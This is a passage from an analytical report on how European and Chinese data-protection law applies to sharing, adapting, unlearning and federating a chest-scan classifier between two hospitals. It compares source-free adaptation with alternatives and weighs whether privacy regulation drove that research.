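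The evidence that hospital A used its chest scans lawfully is mostly in consent forms, ethics approvals and the text of national laws, which hospital A can send to hospital B without sending any scans. With the scans, hospital B could also check whether names were still attached and whether the number of patients matched hospital A's description, but not whether the patients consented.

CNIL, the French authority, recommends checks for people who reuse datasets in *AI system development* (2026). These checks apply to models only by analogy. The reuser should confirm that the dataset's description names its source, and that the dataset is not manifestly the product of a crime or the subject of a sanction that bans its use. There should also be no glaring doubt about the dataset's lawfulness, so the reuser needs enough documentation of how the data were collected. If the dataset contains sensitive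 data, the reuser should make additional checks.

Hospital B could do all this from documents. Because the scans are health data, it would also need the additional checks, so it should ask which Article 9 exception hospital A relied on and read the consent form or research law. According to the CNIL, reusers of public datasets need not verify that the original holder met every obligation, but they must investigate if they learn of a problem, particularly from someone whose data is in the dataset. For data from a third party, the CNIL recommends a contract between holder and reuser to make the checks easier.

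The documents are still hospital A's own account. Hospital B can look up the research law and search for published sanctions, but it has no practical way to check whether hospital A removed the patients who refused. For a classifier from a known hospital with a detailed file, the documents should usually be enough, because the EDPB asks for an appropriate assessment, not a full audit. Documentation would be much weaker evidence for a model from a public download site with a one-line description of its training data.

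A hospital B in Vienna could skip this check if the classifier were anonymous, but it would need a reason to believe that, so it would have to ask for hospital A's attack tests instead. Either way, an organisation in the EU that adapts a model needs documents from the source holder.

### Documentation under the AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some of this documentation for high-risk systems. Article 10 applies to the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. The provider must manage its training data properly, which includes recording where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. Article 11 requires technical documentation that covers the training data, and Article 13 requires instructions for those who use the system. Software that diagnoses disease from scans is normally high-risk, because an outside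 body has to assess it as a medical device.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Hospital A therefore has until August 2028.

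Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had documentation duties under Article 53 of the EU AI Act since August 2025. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (Veale and Quintais, 2026) describes these as broadly about transparency towards regulators and downstream users, alongside duties on intellectual property. These duties could help someone who adapts a large public model, but a chest-scan classifier is too specialised to count as a general-purpose model.

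Even after 2028, hospital B may not receive the information it needs, because the technical documentation is for the authorities and the Act does not entitle every adapter to a copy. The Act may not cover a classifier that is sent only to Shanghai or developed solely for research. The provider of a high-risk system must also sign a declaration that covers compliance with data-protection law. The EDPB says that authorities may take this declaration into account, but that it does not settle whether the provider complied with the GDPR.

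The Act could also impose more duties on an adapter in the EU. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If hospital B, in Vienna, adapted the classifier in a way hospital A had not planned for in its original assessment, B could become responsible for the governance of training data it had never held. Hospital A would have to cooperate and supply the necessary information. Hospital B would do better to settle this in the contract before adapting the classifier.

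### A patient's erasure request

If a patient who consented to training later withdraws consent and asks hospital A to delete their scan, hospital A must remove it from the training set. The withdrawal does not make the earlier training unlawful. If hospital A had relied on a research exception instead of consent, it could refuse only if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, which is hard to argue for one scan among 50,000.

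The request applies to the classifier only if the classifier is not anonymous. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) recommends that a developer who still has the training data first look for the person there, and then test whether the model has memorised their data. Hospital A could do this by running a membership inference attack on the patient's scan. If the tests cannot rule out memorisation, the hospital should tell the patient that the model may have retained some of their data.

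A controller that can show it is unable to identify a person in its model may say so, but must let the person supply further information that could identify them. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues warn in *Models in the dark* (2026) that this rule could become a loophole if authorities interpret it too broadly. Hospital A would have trouble using the rule because it can link its training scans to named patients.

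Retraining without the scan is the most reliable remedy, but lawyers disagree about when a patient can demand it. Graßhoff and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that the right to erasure covers full retraining. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk of disclosure against the cost and difficulty for the developer. In its example, the cost may justify refusing a public figure's request for removal from a large language model. A chest-scan classifier is far cheaper to retrain and its data are far more sensitive, so hospital A would have a weak case for refusing. An earlier version of the CNIL's guidance, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), suggested retraining periodically to handle several requests at once. The GDPR requires a reply within one month, which can be extended by two more.

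Retraining is the simplest way to remove one patient from the classifier, but Hospital A cannot do this if it has deleted the training set, as the storage rules may require. The CNIL does not expect developers to keep identifying data just to answer later requests.

Because there is a copy in Shanghai, hospital A must also notify its recipient. Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Telling one recipient is easy. Graßhoff and colleagues read the French guidance as also requiring the developer to send recipients an updated model and, if necessary, bind them by contract to use it. Under the standard clauses, hospital B would have to erase the patient's data if the processing relied on consent that the patient has withdrawn.

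Replacing the file would not update the adapted classifier, which hospital B trained from the old version. Hospital B would have to adapt the new version from the start. This is quick if it still has its own scans and is still allowed to use them. If it has already passed the adapted classifier to a clinic, the clinic needs the update too. Graßhoff and colleagues call such derived copies "models in the dark", because organisations in a supply chain seldom know of others more than one step away.

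Chinese law could be stricter if the patient were one of hospital B's own. Under Article 47 of the PIPL, a handler that finds deletion technically difficult must stop all handling except storing and protecting the data. Read literally, this would stop hospital B from using a classifier that had memorised the patient's scan until the hospital could remove the scan from it.

### Unlearning without the original data

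Machine unlearning tries to produce the model that retraining would have given, but with less computation. Some methods do this without the original training data. Devalapally and colleagues' method works during source-free adaptation and removes whole classes, such as one disease. But a patient's deletion request concerns one record in a class that the classifier still needs.

Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, aim at removing chosen data from a trained model. A common way to do this is to correct the parameters in a single step:

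θ_new = θ + H⁻¹ g

θ stands for the trained parameters. g is the sum of the gradients for the deleted records, which show how the loss on those records changes with the parameters. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss on the remaining records curves around θ.

A model with one parameter, θ, is fitted by minimising the sum of half the squared distances to its training values, which makes θ their average. For the values 2, 4 and 9, θ is 5. The gradient of the loss on the 9, the value to be deleted, is g = 5 − 9 = −4. H is the second derivative of the loss on the remaining values. Each of them adds 1, so H = 2 and θ_new = 5 − 4/2 = 3, the average of 2 and 4. The calculation uses the number of remaining values but not the values themselves.

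In most models, H depends on the remaining records, which an organisation without the training data does not have. Ahmed and colleagues estimate H without those records and prove guarantees for the result. A neural network's loss has a more complicated shape than the loss in this example, so a single step generally only approximates retraining.

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that no unlearning method can always succeed with only the model and the records to be deleted. Suppose a simple test calls a patient ill if a blood marker is at or above the lowest level seen in any sick patient during training. One hospital's sick patients had levels of 40, 42 and 70, and another's had 40, 65 and 70, so both tests have a threshold of 40. If the patient with 40 asks for deletion, retraining would raise the threshold to 42 at the first hospital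 and 65 at the second. An unlearning method receives the same model and the same request from both hospitals, so it cannot produce the right threshold for both.

Similar proofs exist for medians and for support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. The French data protection authority notes that support vector machines may contain some training records explicitly, which makes it technically possible to act on a request. But finding a record is not enough to undo its effect, because the correct boundary without it may depend on records that the model did not keep. The proofs concern guarantees for every dataset and request, so a method may still work well for a particular patient.

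Radić and colleagues also calculate how much information a model must retain to support deletion. For a threshold classifier trained on n records from N possible values, ordinary training retains about log(N/n) bits of information about the data. Supporting the deletion of up to m records takes at least on the order of m × log(N/n) bits. With 1,000 records and a million possible values, that is about 10 bits for ordinary training and about 1,000 bits to allow for 100 deletions. A classifier designed to allow the deletion of patients' records would therefore have to retain more information about those patients, which would make it harder to prove that the classifier is anonymous.

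These methods also need access to the record being deleted. Hospital B does not have the German patient's scan, and sending it would defeat the purpose of source-free adaptation. Hospital A would have to do the unlearning and send a new version of the classifier. Hospital B would then have both versions, and Graßhoff and colleagues cite studies in which attackers reconstructed deleted data by comparing a model before and after unlearning. The contract should therefore require hospital B to destroy the old version, although hospital A could not easily verify that it had.

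### Purpose limitation for models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, argue that the law has a gap even when everyone follows these rules. In their example, psychiatric patients let a university hospital use recordings of their voices to improve diagnosis. The hospital trains a model to detect depression from speech and makes sure the model is anonymous. It then sells the model to an insurer, which uses it on people who phone to apply for a policy.

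The patients agreed to medical research, but the GDPR's purpose limitation no longer applies once the data are anonymous. The GDPR does cover the insurer's use of the applicants' voices, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that applicants often have to consent or go without insurance. The harm falls mainly on people who were never in the training data, so the patients' rights do little to prevent it.

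One proposal would let people train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. Anyone who trains on a dataset, even an anonymous one, would have to prove its original purpose by tracing the data back to their collection. The proposal's term for this is "backward accountability".

Source-free adaptation makes the reuse of models for other purposes a more pressing concern. The hospital's model might work badly at first on an insurer's phone recordings, because they differ from those of a psychiatric clinic. The insurer could correct this through source-free adaptation, using its own unlabelled recordings and no patient data. An employer that obtained hospital A's classifier could likewise adapt it to screen job applicants' X-rays.

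Fewer models may escape the GDPR than the argument assumes. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier write that models trained with methods such as differential privacy or federated learning are anonymous, but the EDPB's opinion, published eleven months later, requires a case-by-case assessment. This makes the gap smaller, but a developer whose model passes the assessment can still sell it for any purpose.

Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, find existing law stronger. Writing about the sales sector, they treat training, validation and application as separate stages, each of which may change the purpose of processing and require a new compatibility test. This would restrict a shop that trains a model on its delivery records, but would not stop it from selling the finished model if the model were anonymous.

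Commentators disagree about whether purpose limitation suits AI. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, urged the UK regulator to refine how it applies the principle to generative AI. A researcher at HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, found that the principle leaves companies enough room to innovate. The CNIL rejects the claim that developers cannot define a purpose for AI. For general-purpose systems, it asks them to state the type of system and its technically feasible capabilities, and it recommends listing excluded functions. Developers under the GDPR, at least, can therefore define workable purposes for their models.

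On their project page, *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the AI Act does not fill the gap, because its risk assessment does not cover the secondary use of models. This is only partly fair, since the Act classes AI for recruitment and for pricing life and health insurance as high-risk, and so will regulate the insurer's system from December 2027. But Article 10 only requires the provider to record the original purpose of the data, not to keep to it.

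The effect of the proposal depends on how broadly developers can define a purpose. If "medical care" is specific enough, hospital B can adapt the classifier and use it on its own patients, while an insurer cannot. If the purpose is the treatment of hospital A's own patients, the rule would also ban the transfer to Shanghai, though few of those patients would probably object to the transfer. Hospital A can already achieve part of this by licensing the classifier for diagnosis only and forbidding hospital B to pass it on, but the contract would not bind an insurer that obtained a copy anyway.

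## Other ways to train under the same rules

Besides sending its scans or its classifier to Shanghai, hospital A could train a joint model with hospital B, send artificial scans, or let researchers work with the real scans on a controlled computer. Each option can comply with the rules under some conditions, so the rules alone do not explain why anyone chooses source-free adaptation. The options differ mainly in what leaves each hospital.

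| Approach | What leaves hospital A | What leaves hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer under contract | Labelled scans | Nothing |
| Federated learning | Model updates, in every round | Model updates, in every round |
| Secure processing environment | Coded scans, which go to a controlled computer | Its own scans, if the project combines the two collections |
| Synthetic data | Artificial labelled scans | Nothing |
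| Source-free adaptation | The finished classifier, once | Nothing |
| Black-box adaptation | Predictions | Its scans, if hospital A runs the interface |
| Public model such as CLIP | Nothing | Nothing |

The disclosure and transfer rules apply to anything in the table that counts as personal data. The last row is the simplest option legally, but CLIP's results on images of staplers and trucks are weak evidence of how well it would work on chest scans.

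### Federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations train one model together while each keeps its own data. A round with the two hospitals has five steps:

1. A server, which hospital A could run, sends the current classifier to both hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans.
3. Each hospital sends back its new parameters, or only the changes to them.
4. The server combines the two versions into one classifier.
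5. The server sends the combined classifier to both hospitals, and the next round begins.

Training stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the classifier is good enough. The usual way to combine the versions is an average weighted by the number of scans:

θ_new = (n_A θ_A + n_B θ_B) / (n_A + n_B)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the hospitals' parameters after local training, and n_A and n_B are their numbers of scans. If a parameter is 0.40 at hospital A, which has 9,000 scans, and 0.60 at hospital B, which has 1,000, the new value is 0.42.

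Each hospital can work out the other's contribution from the average. Hospital A knows its own 0.40 and the numbers of scans, so it can calculate that hospital B's value was (0.42 × 10,000 − 0.40 × 9,000) / 1,000 = 0.60. Averaging hides each contribution much better when dozens of hospitals take part and nobody sees their separate updates.

Ordinary local training also needs labels, and hospital B has none. Its radiologists could label some scans, or it could train its copy of the model with a loss that needs no labels, such as SHOT's. The alignment term in conventional adaptation is harder to use because it compares both hospitals' features directly. The hospitals would have to exchange features or summaries of them, which may reveal more about patients than parameters do.

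### Whether the updates are personal data

The EU institutions' data-protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), examined this question with the Spanish data-protection authority in *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, which lists three places where personal data may occur: the training inside each organisation, the exchange of updates, and the finished model. Hospital A's training clearly involves personal data because it uses its own patients' scans, even if they never leave the building.

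The test for the updates is whether someone could extract information from them about a person in the training data. According to the EDPS, each controller has to decide this case by case when it designs the system, and may not simply assume that the updates are anonymous. The report adds that reconstructing the training data is complicated and succeeds for only a fraction of it.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes reconstruct a scan from a model update. Suppose the model's first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds a number called a bias, and the update comes from a single scan. The gradient for each weight is the pixel's value times an error term, while the gradient for the bias is the error term alone. If two pixels have the values 0.2 and 0.7 and the error term is −0.3, the gradients are −0.06, −0.21 and −0.3. Dividing the first two by the third recovers the original pixel values,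 0.2 and 0.7. An update from thousands of scans over many training steps mixes their contributions, so this division no longer works.

The EDPS rightly considers federated learning less risky than exchanging full datasets, but federated learning compares less well with source-free adaptation. In source-free adaptation, hospital A sends one file and hospital B sends nothing. In a federation, hospital A sends a new version every round, and an attacker can study the differences between versions. Hospital B also has to send updates, which are trained on Chinese patients' data. If these count as personal information, hospital B needs an export route under the PIPL, and hospital A still has to comply with the GDPR's transfer rules for its own updates.

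### What a federation costs and gains

The University of Pennsylvania and Intel led one of the largest medical federations, for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. It used scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. The resulting model was 33% better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons aim to remove. This comparison shows the benefit of training on many more patients, but it does not measure how much accuracy the federation lost by not pooling the scans.

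No single hospital sees enough patients with a rare tumour, so a federation can train a model that none of its members could have trained alone. Source-free adaptation doesn't do this, because the classifier learns from hospital A's patients first and hospital B's later, and only hospital B gets the improved version. If hospital A also wants a better classifier, it has a good reason to prefer a federation.

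Running a federated learning system takes continuous work from everyone. Participants need compatible software and labels that mean the same thing at every site, and the server has to handle members that are slow or drop out. Nobody can inspect all the data, so a mislabelled collection at one hospital is hard to spot. The EDPS suggests checking whether each member's update improves the joint model, but that requires a trustworthy test set. A member could also send a deliberately harmful update. Differences between scanners slow training, and a common remedy is to let each hospital keep its own batch normalisation layers.

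The EDPS notes that federated learning can save communication when the databases are much larger than the model, but the saving also depends on the number of rounds. Liang and colleagues gave file sizes for SHOT of 173 megabytes for the model and 7,885 for the images. At those sizes, each member would send and receive a total of 346 megabytes per round. After 23 rounds it would have moved more data than the whole image collection, whereas source-free adaptation moves 173 megabytes once.

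### Secure processing environments

A secure processing environment is a controlled computer system where approved researchers can analyse sensitive data but cannot take it away. It is central to the European Health Data Space, a scheme for sharing health data created by Regulation (EU) 2025/327. Most of the regulation's rules on reusing health data for research and similar purposes apply from 26 March 2029.

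Suppose hospital B is in Vienna and wants to use the German scans to adapt the classifier. It applies to a health data access body, a public authority that decides who may reuse health data. If the authority grants a permit, it requests the scans from hospital A and provides them in the secure environment, normally with codes in place of names. Only the people named in the permit can log in, and the system records what they do. If the permit allows combining the two collections, hospital B can add its own scans and run conventional adaptation on both.

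Hospital B must then download the classifier to diagnose new patients in its own wards. Under Article 73, the access body must review every download request and may release only non-personal data. Schlünder, Bodi and colleagues (2025) state the rule more narrowly in *D7.1 Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment*, saying that only anonymised, aggregate results may leave. The regulation mentions statistics only as one example of non-personal data, so its wording leaves room for a neural network.

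*D7.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on data minimisation, pseudonymisation, anonymisation* (Brinkmann, Augello and colleagues, 2026) is later guidance that deals with models directly. It makes the researcher responsible for reducing the privacy risk and leaves the final decision to the access body. If a model is too large to assess, the guideline advises the researcher to train it on anonymised data or use a method such as differential privacy. Before asking to export the private model, the researcher can measure the loss of accuracy by comparing it with an ordinary model inside the environment. A model that stays inside to produce aggregate results does not need this protection.

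The exported classifier therefore raises much the same question as hospital A's does in source-free adaptation, but here a public authority answers it before the file leaves. Hospital A would make its own assessment and might hear from a regulator years later. Review before export is safer for the hospitals, but it depends on authorities having enough skilled staff.

Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2026), in *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies*, doubt that they will. They write that large aggregate tables are easy to check, but that a complex mix of data types can be impossible to check, and that access bodies would need experts in every field of health research. They would rather access bodies trained researchers to anonymise their results, stored everything that leaves, and examined it closely if a concern arose. This is hard to reconcile with Article 73, which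 requires a review of each download request.

They also count 15 secure environments operating in Europe that handle individual-level health data for reuse, excluding those that serve a single organisation or project. Their proposal for the new system includes federated learning between environments. Intermediate updates would stay inside a network of trusted environments because it is hard to tell whether the updates are anonymous, and the researcher would receive only the final model, after review. The regulation does not oblige access bodies to offer this.

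Both sets of 2026 guidance come from TEHDAS2, a joint project of European health bodies, and neither is binding. The Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set binding requirements for the environments.

### Who can use the European system

For an adapter inside the EU, the new system weakens one of the best arguments for source-free adaptation. Hospital A will have to cooperate with the access body, so a hospital in Vienna may be able to use the German scans even if hospital A would never have sent them voluntarily. Patients can opt out of this reuse, but opting out does not affect permits the authority has already granted.

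Hospital B in Shanghai is in a much weaker position. Under Article 91, an applicant outside the EU is eligible only if its country joins the European network or gives EU applicants access on terms no more restrictive than the EU's own, and the Commission must confirm this. The provision on countries joining the network does not apply until 2035. Access bodies must also keep the personal data in the EU or in a country with an adequacy decision, and China has no such decision.

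Hospital A could itself apply for a joint project and bring the Chinese scans into a German environment, but hospital B would then need to comply with China's export rules. Even anonymous results might face limits when sent back to China. Article 88 treats some non-personal health data as highly sensitive when they go to a user in a third country, if someone could still be identified by unusual means, as with data about a small number of patients.

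The system can create a source-free situation. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once, by up to ten more. The data must be deleted within six months of the permit's expiry. Hospital B in Vienna will then have the exported classifier but no German scans, unless it applies again.

Muda, Testa and Marelli (2026), in *The European Health Data Space Needs AI Model Sharing Provisions*, object that the regulation does not say who may use the models that researchers train in the system. A company could therefore turn European patients' data into a proprietary model that the hospitals supplying the data cannot access. They want rules that require such models to be shared. Until such rules exist, hospital A could protect itself better through a contract for joint training than through the public system, where it has to provide its scans and has no right to the resulting classifier.

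### Synthetic data

Hospital A could train a generator on its labelled scans, use it to produce artificial ones, and send these to Shanghai. Hospital B would use them as source data in conventional adaptation. It could also try several model designs, which is difficult if it has only one finished classifier.

Some source-free methods also use artificial images, but hospital B has to create them from the classifier alone. Hospital A has the real scans, so it can check whether its artificial images show disease correctly and whether any copies a patient's scan. It can then send a fixed set of images and keep the generator, which might reveal more if hospital B could query it without limit.

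Brinkmann and colleagues warn that synthetic data are not automatically anonymous. They recommend measuring how closely the data match the originals, how useful they are for the task, and how much they reveal about individuals. These aims conflict. A generator that reproduces every unusual lung gives hospital B better training data but also comes closer to reproducing real patients' data. Differential privacy can limit this risk, as it did for the image generators in *DIME*.

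VisDA, one of the two benchmarks for SHOT, gives a rough idea of how training on artificial data affects accuracy, because its source data are computer renderings of three-dimensional objects. Before adaptation, the model trained on them was right less than half the time on real photographs. A modern generator trained on real scans should produce a smaller gap, but the result still shows that artificial source data can add a domain shift of their own.

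Synthetic data fit better than source-free adaptation when hospital B needs labelled examples for several projects, or when hospital A will soon have to delete its training scans. Synthetic data that meet the GDPR's test for anonymity could stay in use after the scans are deleted.

### Transfer under contract

The simplest option is to send the scans lawfully. European hospitals share images on a large scale. For example, PadChest contains more than 160,000 chest X-rays from about 67,000 patients of a hospital in Alicante, Spain, and researchers can download it after accepting a research-use agreement. Such a release relies on the images no longer identifying patients, and the EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines would require the dataset's holders to examine closely whether that is true. Schlünder and colleagues confirm that the European Health Data Space does not replace such data-sharing agreements.

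A commentary from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that sending European data abroad for pooled global datasets is "now a legal liability". This is a fair warning for a company that continuously collects patient data in many countries, but it goes too far for a single coded dataset, which the GDPR still allows to be transferred after a careful assessment. For that transfer, hospital A needs legal advice on Chinese law, notices to patients and, under German law, either consent or a research law that permits the disclosure.

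In return, hospital B gets real labelled scans that it can inspect for errors and use with any method. The scans are less certain to improve the classifier, because source images made little difference in Wang, Han and colleagues' tests on similar collections. A transfer is easier to justify when the scans also serve another purpose, such as comparing how radiologists in the two countries label disease.

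A contract is often the best choice for data that do not concern people, such as bearing signals. But if the recipient is a competitor, a factory may prefer to send only a trained model.

### Three situations for the two hospitals

If hospital A has deleted its scans, it cannot send them, train on them in a federation or upload them to a secure environment. It has only what it made from them beforehand, usually the classifier and occasionally a synthetic dataset. Hospital B then has few serious alternatives to source-free adaptation. It could train a new model from a public one, or ask its radiologists to label enough scans to train its own. It should still ask whether hospital A has deleted every copy of the scans or only the training copy.

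If hospital A still has the scans but will not cooperate further, hospital B can adapt a classifier it already has. Federated learning requires hospital A to take part in every round, and a contract requires its signature. Without hospital A's cooperation, however, hospital B can no longer get documents about the training data from it, or updates after a patient's erasure request. From 2029, an EU hospital will have the access body as an alternative.

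If both hospitals are willing to train together, the law allows several methods, so source-free adaptation is worth choosing only if it has advantages over the others. It needs the fewest resources when only hospital A has labels and only hospital B needs a better classifier. Once hospital B can label scans and hospital A wants to benefit too, a federation is more useful, particularly if other hospitals join.

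| Situation | Option to try first | What to settle before starting |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A has deleted its scans; hospital B has the classifier | Source-free adaptation | Enough labelled scans at hospital B to test the result |
| Hospital A must delete its scans soon | Synthetic data, as well as the classifier | Whether the artificial scans are anonymous and show disease correctly |
| Hospital A no longer cooperates; hospital B is in Shanghai | Source-free adaptation | Where the training data came from, using the documents hospital B already has |
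| Hospital A no longer cooperates; hospital B is in Vienna, after March 2029 | Secure processing environment | Fees, waiting time and whether the authority will release the classifier |
| Both are willing; only hospital A has labels | Source-free adaptation | Whether the classifier is anonymous; if not, the disclosure and transfer rules apply |
| Both are willing, both have labels and both want a better classifier | Federated learning | Whether the updates are personal data, and who runs the server |
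| Both are willing, but hospital A wants to keep its parameters secret | Black-box adaptation | Who runs the interface, since hospital B's scans may have to cross the border |
| Hospital B needs real labelled scans for several purposes | Transfer under contract | Patients' consent or a research law, and an assessment of Chinese law |

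## Whether regulation caused the research

The fifth premise is that privacy law explains why researchers developed source-free methods and why organisations use them. If this is true, then without the GDPR and the DSL the methods would have appeared later, or fewer people would have worked on them or adopted them. All the evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe the past decade without those laws.

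### The order of events

Research on adapting a classifier without its source data began before the GDPR applied. An early example is *Adapted Domain Specific Class Means* (Csurka, Chidlovskii and Clinchant, 2015), from Xerox's research centre near Grenoble. Its method used only the average features of each class from the source data and adjusted those averages to the unlabelled target data. In the two-hospital case, hospital A would send Shanghai no scans, only one list of numbers for its healthy patients and one for its diseased patients. On a variety of datasets, the method did about as well as one that had all the source data.

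The same team presented two more papers in August 2016. Chidlovskii, Clinchant and Csurka (2016), presented at a data-mining conference, said that access to source data is routinely limited by "legal and contractual constraints between data owners and data customers". In *Transductive Adaptation of Black Box Predictions*, Clinchant, Csurka and Chidlovskii (2016) added that data may contain sensitive topics and that owners are often reluctant to share them. In that paper, the owner keeps the data and only lets others submit new examples for a decision. This setting is now called black-box adaptation. Xerox's patent application, *Transductive Adaptation of Classifiers without Source Data* (Chidlovskii, Clinchant and Csurka, 2017), became public in June 2017.

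The main deep-learning methods came in 2020, and their developers seem to have known little of this work. *Domain Adaptation without Source Data* presented what its developers believed was the first method to adapt a model without any source data in training. In August of that year, *Source Free Domain Adaptation with Image Translation* (2020) still described the problem as rarely investigated. Less than three years later, Yu and colleagues compared more than 30 methods.

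| Date | Law | Research |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | EU adopts the Data Protection Directive | |
| 2015 | | Xerox team adapts class averages |
| April 2016 | EU adopts the GDPR | |
| August 2016 | | Xerox team presents two papers on adaptation without source data |
| May 2018 | GDPR starts to apply | |
| 2020 | | SHOT and other deep-learning methods |
| September 2021 | DSL comes into force | |
| November 2021 | PIPL comes into force | |
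| 2023 | | Surveys of more than 30 methods |

The DSL cannot have prompted the main methods, because China published the first draft of the law in July 2020, about five months after Liang and colleagues released SHOT. Later papers may respond to the DSL, but the field already existed.

The GDPR is harder to rule out as a cause. The EU adopted it four months before the Xerox team's two talks, and companies had known since 2012 that it was coming. Martin and von Grafenstein point out in *Innovation and the GDPR*, a February 2026 review of economic research, that few of the GDPR's rules are wholly new, since it builds on the 1995 directive. European data-protection law could therefore have been one of the "legal constraints" that Xerox had in mind, even if the GDPR was not. The GDPR raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which gave companies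 more reason to worry about existing rules.

The two years between May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, and the 2020 methods are consistent with a response to the regulation, but also with the ordinary course of research. By 2020, researchers had about five years of conventional deep methods to compare with, and the Office-Home benchmark had been available since 2017. Removing the source data was an obvious next problem, and researchers came up with it at least twice, which suggests that they did not need a particular law to prompt them.

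The researchers' locations give a little more evidence. Xerox's laboratory was in France, under EU law, while Liang and colleagues worked in Singapore, and the team behind *Domain Adaptation without Source Data* worked at Yale and two South Korean universities. The GDPR did not stop any of them from using their own benchmark images. It may still have influenced them, because European rules affect what companies elsewhere want to buy and drew attention to privacy worldwide, but this would be a weaker cause than a ban on the data they needed.

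### The reasons researchers give

The table lists the reasons given in ten works from 2016 to 2026, which are examples rather than a random sample. *LEAD* (2024) and *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (Chaddad, Wu and colleagues, 2025) are mentioned here for the first time. *LEAD* is a source-free method for cases where the source and target data have different sets of classes, and *Simulations* compares mostly conventional methods. The last column shows whether privacy law would cover the source data in the experiments.

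| Work | Reason given | Law named with it | Data in the experiments | Covered by privacy law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chidlovskii and colleagues, 2016 | Legal and contractual constraints | None | Private and public datasets | Possibly, for the private ones |
| *Domain Adaptation without Source Data*, 2020 | Privacy, especially where labels identify people | None | Public images of everyday objects | No |
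| Liang and colleagues (SHOT), 2020 | Privacy policy; file size | None | Public images of everyday objects | No |
| *A Curriculum-style Self-training Approach for Source-Free Semantic Segmentation*, 2021 | Data protection laws | None by name | Street scenes, with computer-rendered source images | No, for rendered images |
| Yu and colleagues, 2023 | Privacy, confidentiality, copyright, small devices | None | Others' results on public images | No |
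| *LEAD*, 2024 | Data protection | GDPR, through a guide it cites | Public images of everyday objects | No |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Privacy; storage and processing | GDPR and DSL | Bearing vibrations | No; the DSL covers them as ordinary data |
| Chaddad and colleagues, 2025 | Few medical cases; privacy leaks | GDPR | Public natural and medical images | Only if patients are still identifiable |
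| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | Privacy regulations | None by name | Chest X-rays from seven sites | Yes, unless anonymised |
| Devalapally and colleagues, 2026 | Traces of source data left in the model | GDPR | Everyday objects; public chest X-rays | Only if patients are still identifiable |

None of the five works before 2024 names a law, while four of the five later ones do. Ten works are too few to establish a trend, but one would expect this pattern if researchers started citing the laws after the methods were established.

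Researchers who cite the law tend to cite an overview of it. *LEAD* and a related method, *GLC++* (2024), cite the same practical guide to the GDPR. Wu and colleagues cite a general article on the GDPR and another on the DSL. Such citations are normal in a technical paper, but they do not identify a rule that kept anyone from using particular data. Wu and colleagues also cite several source-free studies of machine faults from 2022 and 2023, one of which has "privacy-preserving" in its title. The privacy argument had therefore spread from photographs of people to machine data before Wu and colleagues cited the laws.

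*Active Source Free Domain Adaptation* (2022), whose method has people label a few well-chosen target examples, also refers to "privacy-preserving scenarios" and cites surveys of privacy techniques in data mining. Many computer scientists treat privacy as a technical problem with its own literature, so the word alone does not show that a researcher was thinking of a law.

Papers on source-free learning mention ownership almost as often as privacy. *Source Free Domain Adaptation with Image Translation* says the approach protects both the people in a dataset and the intellectual property of the organisation that collected it. *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), a review, mentions both data leaks and intellectual property as problems when medical centres share labelled data. Yu and colleagues also mention copyright. They report that labelling a single street scene in full detail can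 take up to 90 minutes, so 1,000 scenes could take up to 1,500 hours, most of a person's working year. A company that has paid for this work has a good reason to share a model but not the labelled images, even if nobody's face appears in them.

Fang and colleagues list cost alongside privacy as a reason for source-free learning, and cost would remain a reason even if the EU repealed the GDPR. They also say that training on very large datasets is especially impractical when a system has to adapt in real time. Yu and colleagues note that some small devices cannot hold the source data.

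The experiments also do not match the stated motive very well. *Domain Adaptation without Source Data* gives faces, fingerprints and iris patterns as examples of sensitive source data, but none of these is a label in its three test collections, Office-31, Office-Home and VisDA. VisDA has "person" as one of its twelve classes, but the people in its source images are computer renderings. Its target images are photographs, and some could be personal data, but a source-free method does not protect them because whoever adapts the model has the target data anyway.

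Researchers usually train the source model themselves and then choose to stop using the source data, as Wu and colleagues did. This is only weak evidence that regulation didn't cause the research, since people developing methods for confidential data still need public benchmarks that others can check. Citing a privacy law in an introduction is also weak evidence that regulation was the cause, because authors write introductions to persuade readers that a problem matters, often after the work is finished, and a well-known law is a convenient reason. Interviews with the researchers, or the grant applications they wrote before starting, would be better evidence of their motives.

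### Patents and the GDPR

Most economists who have looked for effects of the GDPR in larger datasets use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by the law with the change in a similar group that was not. Suppose American firms store 100 units of data before the law and 200 after it, while European firms go from 100 to 148. The European firms store 48% more than before, but 26% less than if they had grown like the American ones. The method attributes this gap to the law, which is correct only if nothing else made the two groups diverge at the same time.

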